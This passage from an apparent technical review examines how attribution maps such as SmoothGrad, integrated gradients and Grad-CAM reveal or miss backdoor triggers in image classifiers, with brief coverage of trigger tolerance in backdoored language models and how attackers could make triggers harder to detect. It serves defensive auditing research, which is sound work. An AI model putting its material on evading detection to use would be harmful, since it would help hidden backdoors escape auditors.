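where Λ again depends on the weights. This bound grows in proportion to σ, and for a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, √m is about 388.

Two upper bounds don't establish a trade-off, because the true errors can be far below them. For example, if a score is a quadratic function of the pixels, its gradient is linear, so symmetric noise cancels exactly. The smoothed map then equals the raw map for every σ, and the fidelity error stays at zero while its bound rises with σ.

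The experiments are better evidence. Ye and Farnia split the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet into two non-overlapping sets and trained a network on each. As σ rose, the distance between the two networks' maps shrank, and each map moved further from its raw version. That distance can shrink just because smoothing makes all gradients smaller, but the two ImageNet networks also produced maps that looked more alike. With a noise scale of 15 per cent, their average structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.163 to 0.227.

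Ye and Farnia also compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map. Smoothing raised the number of shared pixels, divided by the number that appear in either set, from 0.061 to 0.122, or from roughly 57 shared pixels to 109. The smoothed maps of two sound networks therefore still differ in nearly four fifths of their most important pixels. Smoothing did not always make the maps more similar. For Grad-CAM, whose maps are blocky to begin with, it slightly lowered the structural similarity, from 0.872 to 0.846.

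Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the raw gradient, as they state in a footnote, but the raw gradient can itself poorly describe what the model does. For example, when smoothing reveals the previous section's threshold trigger, the change counts as a loss of fidelity under their definition, even though the raw map nearly misses that trigger when it is fully active. When smoothing erases the nine-pixel exact-match trigger, that also counts as a loss of fidelity, but in this case the auditor does lose the evidence.

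So Yeh and colleagues and Ye and Farnia can both be right. This kind of confusion is common. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found that the property called robustness in one paper may be called stability, or even fidelity, in another.

Ye and Farnia recommend more fidelity for people debugging a model's mistakes, and more stability for people using the model to discover something about the world, such as which part of the eye shows signs of anaemia. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) also holds that the right balance depends on the task. Looking for a backdoor is much closer to debugging. A map that was completely stable against changes in the training data could not reveal a backdoor, because it would be the same for a poisoned network and a clean one.

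### When different models look alike

An auditor may have a second model to compare with the suspect, perhaps an earlier version from the same vendor. The comparison helps only if a tampered model's explanations look different from a sound one's. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that smoothing can make the explanation maps of two very different classifiers more alike. They compared ordinary image classifiers with robust versions, adversarially trained to ignore small pixel changes, on 1,735 ImageNet pictures that all of the classifiers got right.

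The raw maps of the robust classifiers showed recognisable outlines of objects, while those of the ordinary classifiers were speckled. Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the ordinary classifiers only. Raising the number of samples to 800 increased the structural similarity between these smoothed maps and the robust classifiers' raw maps to as much as 1.4 times its original value. Guided backpropagation, which cleans up maps by keeping only positive signals on the way back through the network, raised the similarity for one pair of classifiers from 0.239 to 0.377. Integrated gradients showed the same trend. Bansal and colleagues warn of a "false sense of assurance" about a model's robustness.

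Only one map in each pair is smoothed, so the comparison is uneven. But one would expect this result if SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the model, because blurring and adversarial training both make a classifier less responsive to small changes. Ye and Farnia smoothed both maps and found a similar effect for two networks of different design, a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-T. The maps' structural similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is about the similarity between unsmoothed maps from two ResNet-50s trained on separate data.

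Raw maps of two untampered networks already differ so much that a difference between the suspect's map and the reference map is very weak evidence of tampering. Smoothing reduces this background variation. Whether it helps or harms the auditor depends on whether it weakens the background variation more than it weakens the signs of tampering.

Smoothing can strengthen the threshold trigger's signal in the explanation while reducing variation in the background, which is a clear gain. But it weakens the nine-pixel exact-match trigger's signal so much that no plausible reduction in background variation makes up for the loss. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Ye and Farnia included a backdoored network, so their figures apply only to the background.

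### What a limit on change rules out

A stability requirement can also rule out a correct explanation, whatever method the auditor uses. Suppose adding a trigger t to a clean picture x gives x′ = x + t and raises the score of the attacker's class by A points. Ignoring the rest of the model, removing t from x′ lowers that score by A, so a correct attribution Φ must satisfy t·Φ(x′) = A. Subtracting t from x changes nothing because x has no trigger, so Φ must also satisfy t·Φ(x) = 0. The two attributions must therefore differ by at least A/‖t‖.

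If the trigger lies within the radius r and max-sensitivity allows a change of at most s, one of the two predictions must be wrong by at least

(A − s·‖t‖) / 2

When s is small, this is close to half of the backdoor's effect. If an attribution is allowed to change only slightly within some distance of an input, it can't show a behaviour that switches on within that distance.

For SmoothGrad, the bound from Wang and colleagues makes this concrete. The backdoor adds between 0 and A points, and subtracting the constant A/2 from its contribution leaves the gradient as it was, so F is A/2. The backdoor's part of the smoothed map can then change by at most (A/σ²)·‖t‖ between x and x′. The change in the map can account for at most this share of the backdoor's effect:

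(‖t‖/σ)²

A trigger that brightens nine pixels by 0.02 each has a norm of ‖t‖ = 0.06. With σ = 0.15, at most 16 per cent of its effect can show up as a change in the SmoothGrad map.

This limit applies only to triggers that alter the picture slightly. Raising a single pixel from 0.2 to 0.9 moves the picture by 0.7, nearly five times σ, so the argument does not rule out a stable map that shows this trigger. A yellow square moves the picture much further. The limit also depends on how distance is measured. A pattern that changes each of the 150,528 values of a colour picture by 0.001 would be invisible, but its Euclidean length is 0.39, well above σ. Yeh and colleagues measured the radius by the largest change in any one pixel and set it at 0.1. The invisible pattern falls far inside that radius, so a method that scores very well on their max-sensitivity could not reveal it.

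An unstable map may not show the trigger either, because the raw gradient still misses the exact-match trigger when the match is perfect.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a more abstract version: if arbitrarily small input changes can make a model's output jump by any amount, any explanation that meaningfully follows the model must also be unstable. A ReLU network can't quite meet that condition, because its output is continuous, so the finite-distance version is the relevant one for real backdoors. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model gets robust explanations without extra measures.

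Measurements by Yeh and colleagues fit this. When they replaced an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one, the max-sensitivity of the gradient attribution fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36, without any smoothing. But robust networks can be less accurate. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the robust version of one ImageNet classifier was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the original. A network with a subtle trigger can't be made stable near that trigger without some loss, because the attacker has made its answer depend on a small change.

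### Scores that penalise a correct change

If an explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour changes, a robustness score shouldn't penalise every change. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues made this objection to the usual robustness scores in *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025). These scores compare the attributions of inputs that look alike to a person and largely ignore how much the model's output differs between them, so an attribution method can get a bad score for correctly describing an unstable network. *There is More to Attention* (2025) had criticised one widely used stability score on the same grounds two months earlier.

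The difference in outputs can be large. In one example from Kiourti and colleagues, the classifier misclassified about half of the noisy copies when random noise was at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85 per cent when it was at most 0.06. A map that changed along with those answers might have accurately reflected the classifier's behaviour.

They propose comparing an input's attribution only with those of similar inputs that get the same answer with nearly the same score. For each picture, they train a small generative network to produce such inputs and take the average distance between the attributions. To test the measure, they trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three datasets, including chest X-rays. The usual sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the good and bad classifiers. For example, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method on the good digit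 classifier and the most robust on the bad one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both.

Kiourti and colleagues also report that SmoothGrad, the second most robust method, had the lowest fidelity. The fidelity test sets random groups of pixels to a neutral value and checks whether the groups' summed attributions match the fall in the score. This favours integrated gradients and similar methods, which multiply the gradient by the change in pixel value, as the test requires. SmoothGrad normally doesn't. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues had advised comparing the two kinds of attribution separately, and when they did so, SmoothGrad generally had lower infidelity than the raw gradient.

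For a backdoor audit, the new measure removes an unfair penalty on maps that move to the trigger when it appears. The model gives different answers for a clean picture and its triggered version, so the measure never compares them. For the same reason, it doesn't penalize a map that stays exactly the same when the trigger appears.

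## When smoothing brings a trigger into view

The exact-match trigger in the earlier calculation vanishes under noise because a slight mismatch switches it off. The triggers that researchers plant in image classifiers usually tolerate much larger mismatches. If a trigger keeps working in the noisy copies, averaging over those copies can make it easier to find.

### Steady answers around a trigger

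Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Backdoor Smoothing* that the attacker's answer is stable when a little noise is added to an image containing a trigger. A picture of a dog with a small trigger in the corner has nearly the same pixel values as the original, but a little noise doesn't bring back the answer "dog".

They add Gaussian noise to a picture 250 times and record the classifier's answer for each copy. If p_k is the share of copies that the classifier assigns to class k, their measure is the entropy of the answers:

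W(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

W is zero if every copy gets the same answer. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 2.3 when each class gets a tenth of the copies.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, with triggers in the lower right corner. The networks gave the attacker's answer for about 99 per cent of triggered pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, Grosse and colleagues compared 25 clean test pictures with 25 that contained the trigger. Noise often changed the network's answers for the clean pictures but hardly ever for the triggered ones, and the difference was clearest at small noise scales. Adding a pattern that the network had never seen in training did not make its answers steadier, so the steadiness came from the learned trigger rather than from pasting a shape onto the picture.

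Networks that had learned their trigger better tended to make steadier predictions. The correlation between the trigger's success rate and the mean W was −0.58 across 79 pairs of network and target class on Fashion-MNIST, and −0.77 across 17 networks on CIFAR-10. Grosse and colleagues also built a statistical test that compares the spread of W in two batches of pictures. It separated working triggers from clean pictures and unlearned patterns with an area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) of 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10.

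The set-up may explain part of the contrast on CIFAR-10. To avoid overfitting, Grosse and colleagues stopped training when the networks classified only about 60 per cent of clean pictures correctly, and such a network will give unstable answers for ordinary pictures anyway. But the Fashion-MNIST networks, which were correct about 90 per cent of the time, showed the same effect.

If the model's answers stay steady across SmoothGrad's noisy copies of a triggered input, the trigger still works in most of them, so the blurred model has the backdoor too. But the map may still fail to highlight the trigger, because a deeply saturated trigger also gives steady answers and its smoothed gradient is close to zero. Checking this requires a direct test, such as SmoothGrad's score in the BackX benchmark.

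Whether a trigger survives smoothing also depends on the noise scale. Even the nine-pixel exact-match trigger would keep 84 per cent of its height at σ = 0.01, but only 0.003 per cent at σ = 0.15. Surviving very small noise is therefore weak evidence that a trigger would survive SmoothGrad's usual settings.

A steady answer also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues repeated their test with universal perturbations, which are patterns computed after training that each make a network misclassify many pictures. The results were inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, the answers were less uniform with these patterns than for clean pictures (an area of 0.05), and on Fashion-MNIST the test did about as well as guessing (0.56).

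Grosse and colleagues then used Neural Cleanse, a detection method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign every picture to one chosen class. It produced such a pattern for every class, in both clean and backdoored networks. Each pattern worked on all the training pictures they tried, and their test flagged every pattern as a backdoor. A steady answer therefore shows that a pattern overrides the rest of the picture, but not that anybody planted it.

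### Recovering a trigger from one clean picture

An auditor who has no triggered input can use noise-averaging to search for the trigger. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, introduced a method for this called SmoothInv. It needs the model's gradients and a single clean picture:

1. Choose a clean picture x and a candidate target class. Start with a change p of zero.
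2. Make 40 copies of x + p, each with fresh Gaussian noise.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and average the probabilities that it gives the target class. Call this average G(x + p).
4. Compute the gradient of log G with respect to p, and move p a fixed distance in that direction.
5. If p is now longer than a preset limit, shorten it to the limit. (Sun and Kolter use Euclidean lengths of 5 and 10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.)
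6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 400 rounds, then look at x + p.

The averaging in step 3 comes from randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter that answer. Sun and Kolter use smoothing for its robustness, without relying on the proof.

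Every step of SmoothInv in fact follows a SmoothGrad map. Write F for the probability that the original classifier gives the target class, and ε_i for the noise in copy i. Then

∇ log G(x + p) = Σ_i ∇F(x + p + ε_i) / Σ_i F(x + p + ε_i)

The numerator is the sum of raw gradients that SmoothGrad averages. The denominator is a single positive number, so it changes the length of the result but not its direction. A SmoothGrad map of a clean picture gives the slope at a point where the backdoor is dormant, whereas SmoothInv repeatedly changes the picture by following the slope, which may eventually activate the backdoor.

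Sun and Kolter tried this on four backdoored networks, from ten starting pictures each. They added the recovered change to other clean pictures and counted how often the network gave the attacker's answer. For comparison, they ran the same search without noise:

| Network and trigger | True trigger | Search without noise | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI network, polygon of 1,126 pixels | 100% | 36% | 88% |
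| Two-class ImageNet network, 30-by-30 square | 54% | 54% | 88% |
| ImageNet network, nine pixels | 99.3% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet network, one pixel | 79.7% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Neural Cleanse, which normally works from a set of pictures, managed at most 16 per cent when it had only one.

SmoothInv's lead over the search without noise is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. For each starting picture, Sun and Kolter report the best of eight combinations of noise scale and length limit, and a search without noise has fewer settings to try. The TrojAI network came with only five clean pictures, so its figures are rough. For three of the four networks, the recovered change works better than the true trigger, by a wide margin in two, so it can't simply be a copy of the trigger.

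The location of the recovered pattern is better evidence than the success rates. For the one-pixel and nine-pixel triggers, SmoothInv drew high-contrast pixels in the top left corner, where the real triggers go. For the nine-pixel trigger, it did so even when the starting picture was all white or all black. For the TrojAI network, it drew a green patch on the main object, like the real polygon. The result for the 30-by-30 square was less clear, with scattered patches that had the right colours but varied in position.

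The auditor doesn't need to know the target class in advance, because she can run the search for each class. In these four networks, only the change found for the attacker's class worked on other pictures.

Sun and Kolter say that SmoothInv fails on triggers that aren't patches, such as a slight warping of the image, a photo filter or a faint pattern over the whole image. They suspect that the limit on Euclidean length suits only patches.

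### Why averaging helps the search

An ordinary classifier has many adversarial directions, which are faint changes that push a picture into another class without looking like anything recognisable. A search that follows the raw gradient tends to find these changes. But most of them depend on the exact pixel values around them, so they barely raise the average score for the other class over noisy copies of the picture. To raise that average, a change has to work on many copies at once, and in a backdoored network the trigger is a very strong candidate. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that the raw maps of robust classifiers showed recognisable outlines of objects.

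In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show that a search without noise can easily miss the backdoor. They used the raw gradient to push pictures out of their correct class in backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, and the attacker's class was among the least common results. When they targeted the attacker's class in a network with a patch trigger, changes of at most 8/255 per pixel moved 98 per cent of pictures into it. But they stress that reaching the class does not show that a change activated the backdoor, because it may have worked as an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

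Averaging also lets the search detect a trigger from further away. For example, the patch in the earlier calculation switches on when the mean brightness of nine pixels passes one half. If the search starts from a black corner, the smoothed gradient towards this trigger is practically zero at σ = 0.15, 0.009A at σ = 0.5 and 0.13A at σ = 1.0, where A is the number of points that the backdoor adds. Sun and Kolter used noise scales from 0.12 to 1.0, and the larger ones tended to give clearer patterns for their one-pixel and nine-pixel triggers. More noise would not help with the exact-match trigger, because the smoothed gradient from a black corner towards nine white pixels stays below 10⁻¹³ A at every noise scale.

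Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, solve a similar problem by smoothing the goal of the search instead of the input. Their auditor can run the model but can't compute gradients, so she has to propose triggers and count how many pictures' labels each one flips. A slightly better trigger usually flips no additional labels, which leaves the search without guidance. *DeBackdoor* replaces the count with a continuous score that reflects small improvements. The score follows the true success rate almost exactly (a correlation of 0.9998).

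### How much noise real triggers tolerate

SmoothInv can only find a trigger that still works on the noise-averaged classifier. Sun and Kolter checked this for their own networks. The clean accuracy here is for the network with the nine-pixel trigger, and the other network's was similar:

| Noise scale σ | Clean accuracy | Nine-pixel trigger works | One-pixel trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
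| 0.12 | 33.4% | 99.8% | 89.6% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 94.9% | 88.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.0% | 40.1% | 81.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 97.0% |

Near SmoothGrad's usual noise scale, the noise halves the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures but doesn't affect the nine-pixel trigger, so this trigger must be much wider than the calculated exact-match one. A pure threshold trigger would still work in more than half of the noisy copies at any noise scale. This one doesn't, so either the pixels have to match to some degree, or noise in the rest of the picture pushes the network towards other classes.

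The one-pixel figures at high noise need caution because, when a network gets almost every noisy picture wrong, the noise itself may be making it assign pictures to the attacker's class, even without the trigger. Measuring how often the network assigns noisy pictures without the trigger to that class would settle this.

Removing the noise can hide a trigger that would still work under noise alone. In one version of SmoothInv, a diffusion model (a network that removes noise from pictures) processes each copy before it goes to the classifier. At σ = 0.5, this raised the clean accuracy of the nine-pixel network from zero to 57.7 per cent but cut the trigger's success rate from 40.1 to 1.7 per cent. The denoiser apparently removed the trigger along with the noise. This version of SmoothInv did worse on all four networks.

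Abad and colleagues measured how deeply a trigger saturates by changing a network's internal features instead of the pixels. They took the average shift that a patch trigger causes in the features of a CIFAR-10 network and added it in increasing amounts to the features of 100 clean pictures. The mean probability of the attacker's class rose smoothly from 7 per cent with no shift to about 90 per cent at 0.6 of the full shift, and was close to 100 per cent at the full shift and beyond. The curve has the same S-shape as the one calculated for the threshold trigger, and the real trigger lies on its flat part.

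Width varies a good deal between attacks. *TrojanTO* (2025) planted triggers, each consisting of particular input values, in models that control simulated robots. When these values were randomly varied by up to 5 per cent, the attack's success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.90 for one robot and barely changed for the other two. In *BackdoorIDS* (2026), one image trigger appeared to stop working under heavy JPEG compression, while another was stable at least under moderate compression.

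*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes narrow backdoors that depend on which hardware runs the model. They survive input noise of up to about 1,000 times the gap between neighbouring numbers in the computer's arithmetic (1,000 units in the last place), then fade quickly. For a 32-bit pixel value just below 1, that limit is about 0.00006, and SmoothGrad's usual noise is about 2,500 times larger.

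Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so for text, researchers change the trigger's tokens instead. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in models from three families. They then tested 100 random subsets of its tokens at each length. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. They saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

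Other backdoors still work after some changes to the trigger but not after others. *BadEngram* (2026), which plants a backdoor in a language model's memory component, reports a success rate of 96.6 per cent for the exact trigger and 79.75 per cent for its first five tokens. The rate was close to zero when the same tokens were reversed or shuffled. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored chat models with 7 billion parameters also responded to different trigger words and to triggers elsewhere in the prompt.

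A tolerant text trigger may still be hard to find with gradients. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered only about 16 per cent of the triggers planted in a language model, roughly what random sentences would achieve. Bullwinkel and colleagues did better by getting models to repeat their own poisoned training examples and searching those examples for triggers. They detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

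Attackers can partly control how much variation a trigger tolerates. An attacker who wants a sticker to work in photographs needs a tolerant trigger, as Gu and colleagues did with their Post-it. But Reese and colleagues point out that more inputs activate a more tolerant trigger, which makes accidental discovery more likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could make a trigger more specific. The successes of *Backdoor Smoothing* and SmoothInv therefore apply to triggers that still work under noise, and future triggers may not.

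Attackers can also make backdoors harder for gradient-based searches to find. But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct the rule that sets off a backdoor if the backdoor entered the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and as many labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs as the attacker used. An auditor who has not yet found a triggered input doesn't have these examples.

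## Averaging along a path and over image regions

SmoothGrad measures slopes close to the input, so it misses a trigger whose effect levelled off further away. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a longer stretch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the input x. The picture fades in from black, and the method collects the gradient on the way:

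IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels. The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

This holds because each small step changes the score by the gradient times the step, and these changes add up to the whole difference. For the toy bright-square detector and a black baseline, the derivative is 100 along one tenth of the path and zero elsewhere, so its average is 10. The square gets an attribution score of 10, equal to the number of points the detector adds, whereas the raw gradient at full brightness is zero.

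The same reasoning applies to any backdoor that adds B(x) points to the score and depends only on the trigger's pixels. Integrated gradients assigns those pixels a combined B(x) − B(x′) points from the backdoor, however sharp B is. With a black baseline, it therefore gives the full A points to each of two white triggers that SmoothGrad leaves blank in the earlier calculations, the nine-pixel exact match and the bright patch ten σ past its threshold.

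### Steps that miss the jump

For an ordinary network, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5 per cent of the true change in the network's output, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

Averaging gradients at too few points along a path can miss a sudden change in the output. Suppose the output is 0 for the first 90 per cent of the path, rises to 10 between 90 and 91 per cent, then stays there. The slope on the rise is 1,000. With 20 steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, the points nearest the rise are at 87.5 and 92.5 per cent, so every gradient is zero and the attributions sum to 0. With 200 steps, two points land on the rise, at 90.25 and 90.75 per cent, and the sum is 2 × 1,000 / 200 = 10.

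Between these, more steps don't necessarily bring the sum closer to 10. With 26 steps, one point lands on the rise and the sum is 38. Ordinary errors shrink much more predictably. In a test on synthetic data, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the error of a related method roughly halved with each doubling of the steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound that is also inversely proportional to the number of steps, but it assumes a limit on how fast the gradient changes along the path. A ReLU network has no such limit where the path crosses one of its kinks.

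The auditor can detect this error by checking completeness, because the output changes by 10 but the attributions add up to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend making this comparison every time and adding steps if the two values disagree. The check takes little compute, and SmoothGrad has no equivalent.

But the check covers only the total. If another part of the picture lowers the output by 10 between 60 and 61 per cent of the path, twenty steps miss both changes, so the attributions sum to 0. The true difference is also 0, so the check passes.

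Measuring the output along the path is safer. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that first computes the score at evenly spaced points, then puts more gradient steps where it rises. In the original example, the score is 0 at 90 per cent of the path and 10 at 95 per cent, which locates the rise even though no gradient step has landed on it. Taking twenty midpoint steps within that stretch puts four points on the rise and gives the correct sum. Walker and colleagues found that this made little difference to plain integrated gradients on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which had no planted triggers.

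Other ways of placing the steps may not help. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) chooses the points to minimise an estimate of the error, based on how fast the gradient changes at each point. At the twenty points in the example, the gradient is zero and isn't changing, so the estimated error would also be zero. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by building a network whose score is a polynomial of known degree, so a handful of points gives the exact integral. This doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model and can't choose its architecture.

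For the exact-match trigger, the number of steps needed depends on the trigger's size. With white pixels, a black baseline and the earlier width of 0.05, nearly all of the rise for a nine-pixel trigger comes in the last 5 per cent of the path, and 50 midpoint steps give 1.07A. For a 20-by-20 grey-scale trigger under the same conditions, the rise occupies less than the last 1 per cent, so 50 steps give only 0.01A, while 500 give 1.03A. The usual settings are therefore adequate for a small patch but can miss a large pattern that must match exactly.

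### A correct total in a noisy map

The trigger may be hard to see even when it gets its full credit. On the flat parts of the path, individual pixels can have large gradients whose effects cancel in the total. Completeness constrains only that total, so these pixels can still show up in the map. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path where the output reached 90 per cent of its final value. The map from the flat part after that point was noisier than the map from the steep part before it, and the map from the whole path looked more like the noisier one.

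Walker and colleagues respond by multiplying each gradient by the slope of the score along the path. This strongly favours mechanisms that change the score over a short stretch of the path. If an ordinary object adds 10 points evenly along the path and a trigger adds 10 points within 1 per cent of it, integrated gradients gives each of them 10. The weighted version gives the object 200 and the trigger 10,100, about 50 times as much.

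That could be very useful to an auditor, but the weighted scores sum to 10,300 when the output changed by 20, so she would also have to run ordinary integrated gradients to keep the completeness check.

### What the baseline already contains

The trigger's credit is B(x) − B(x′), so it is zero if the backdoor is equally active at the baseline x′. For example, if the trigger is a black square in a corner, a black baseline image already contains it and activates the backdoor, so the square gets no credit. The completeness check still passes because the backdoor's contribution also cancels in the output difference between x and x′.

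The factor x_i − x′_i is zero for any pixel that has the baseline's colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a patient's blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it gets no credit for a prediction of high risk.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero. For the black square, this check would be more informative than the map, because a black image that scores high for "tench" is suspicious in itself.

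Averaging over several baselines avoids the dependence on one colour. The method known as expected gradients draws a random baseline and a random point on its path for each sample, then averages the results. In the limit, the trigger's pixels receive B(x) minus the average of B over the baselines. The following table applies this rule to nine-pixel triggers, with exact integrals and rounded values:

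| Baseline | White patch, exact match | White patch, mean brightness above one half | Black patch, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | A | A | 0 |
| White image | 0 | 0 | A |
| Uniform random pixels | A | 0.5A | A |
| Noisy copies of the input, σ = 0.15 | A | 0 | A |

Half of the random-pixel baselines have a mean brightness above 0.5, so they already trigger the backdoor.

The last row, for expected gradients, is the most surprising, because SmoothGrad uses the same noisy copies and loses the exact-match triggers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out how similar the two methods are, but expected gradients also samples points between each noisy copy and the input, and multiplies the gradient by the noise. Its scores therefore sum to S(x) − S̃(x), the original model's score minus the blurred model's score. A trigger that survives the blurring contributes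 nothing to that difference, but one that blurring erases contributes nearly its full A points. With 50 samples the standard error is about 0.24A, so the erased trigger would be visible.

Baselines drawn from the training data are another common choice. If the data is poisoned, a few baselines will contain the trigger, but this reduces the trigger's credit only in proportion to their share of the sample. Sampling error is usually a bigger problem. Suppose a trigger adds 10 points within 1 per cent of every path. Of 500 random samples, about five fall in that stretch, give or take two, so the trigger's credit is roughly 10 ± 4.5. With one fixed baseline, 500 evenly spaced steps would give exactly 10. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background.

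The ideal baseline for an auditor would be the same scene without the trigger, for instance an earlier photograph from a fixed camera. Only the trigger's pixels would then differ, so they would get all the credit. A blurred copy of the input is a rough substitute. Blurring greatly changes a small, high-contrast sticker, but it leaves the middle of a large plain square almost unchanged, so the credit would go mainly to the edges.

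### A network with a known answer

Judging whether a baseline has produced a better map is normally hard because nobody knows the correct map. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so that the correct attribution follows from the design. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common one. Each picture has four coloured patches on a nearly black background (RGB 20, 20, 20).

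Each map received an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area the attribution covers). The pass mark was 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a pure black baseline and passed with the true background colour, though the two baselines would look almost the same to a person.

To imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues randomly connected colours that the network was not designed to handle to its counter. Every background pixel passes through these colours on the way from black to (20, 20, 20) and receives a random score. With the true baseline, the background pixels don't change, so they score zero whatever the network does, and part of the improvement is therefore automatic.

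This still matters for real audits, because the half-faded pictures along a path are also unlike anything in the data a network was trained on. But a real photograph has no single background colour that represents the absence of content, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true baseline is very hard to obtain outside their laboratory.

### Grad-CAM and the coarse grid

Grad-CAM averages over space instead of along a path. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record where in the picture a certain feature appears. The method has four steps:

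1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over all the cells of each map. The result is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, and set negative values to zero.
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture.

The grid is 14 by 14 for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and 7 by 7 for many later networks. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). A 3-by-3 trigger fills 0.9 per cent of a cell, and a 20-by-20 trigger fills 39 per cent if it lies within one cell.

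A small trigger can still give its cell a high value, because that value comes from learned features, such as the trigger-only neurons that Gu and colleagues found, rather than from an average of pixel scores. But the auditor cannot tell from the map exactly where the trigger is. If the map highlights one whole cell, more than 99 per cent of the highlighted pixels lie outside the 3-by-3 trigger, and she may well attribute the result to whatever else is in that area.

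The averaging in step 2 can also make the trigger itself look less important. For example, the final layer of a model with a 7-by-7 grid might use a "yellow square" feature only in the bottom right corner. The gradient is 49 in that cell and 0 in the other 48, so the feature's weight, which is the average gradient, is 1. A "harvester" feature has a gradient of 2 everywhere, and so a weight of 2. If the square activates the corner cell and the harvester activates twelve cells, each with strength 1, the square adds 49 points to the model's score and the harvester adds 24. But Grad-CAM gives the corner a value of 1 and each harvester cell a value of 2.

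Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient. In the example, the corner then gets 49 and each harvester cell gets 2. They proved that for networks ending in one fully connected layer, the result exactly matches each cell's contribution to the score. When people compared 250 pairs of maps, they judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger for most kinds of object. For dogs, they judged it larger in 71 per cent of answers and smaller in 14 per cent.

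Many common networks, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, don't have this problem because they average each feature map before a single final layer. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and step 2 changes nothing. Draelos and Carin showed that the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of such networks. Only the coarse grid still limits what the auditor can see.

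In *AttributionLab*, Grad-CAM covered most of the pixels that supported the answer, but enlarging its map blurred it and lowered its precision. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues compared its map with a smoothed version of the correct one, which they did to be fair to coarse methods. That result is little evidence that Grad-CAM can locate a trigger a few pixels wide.

### When grouping pixels helps

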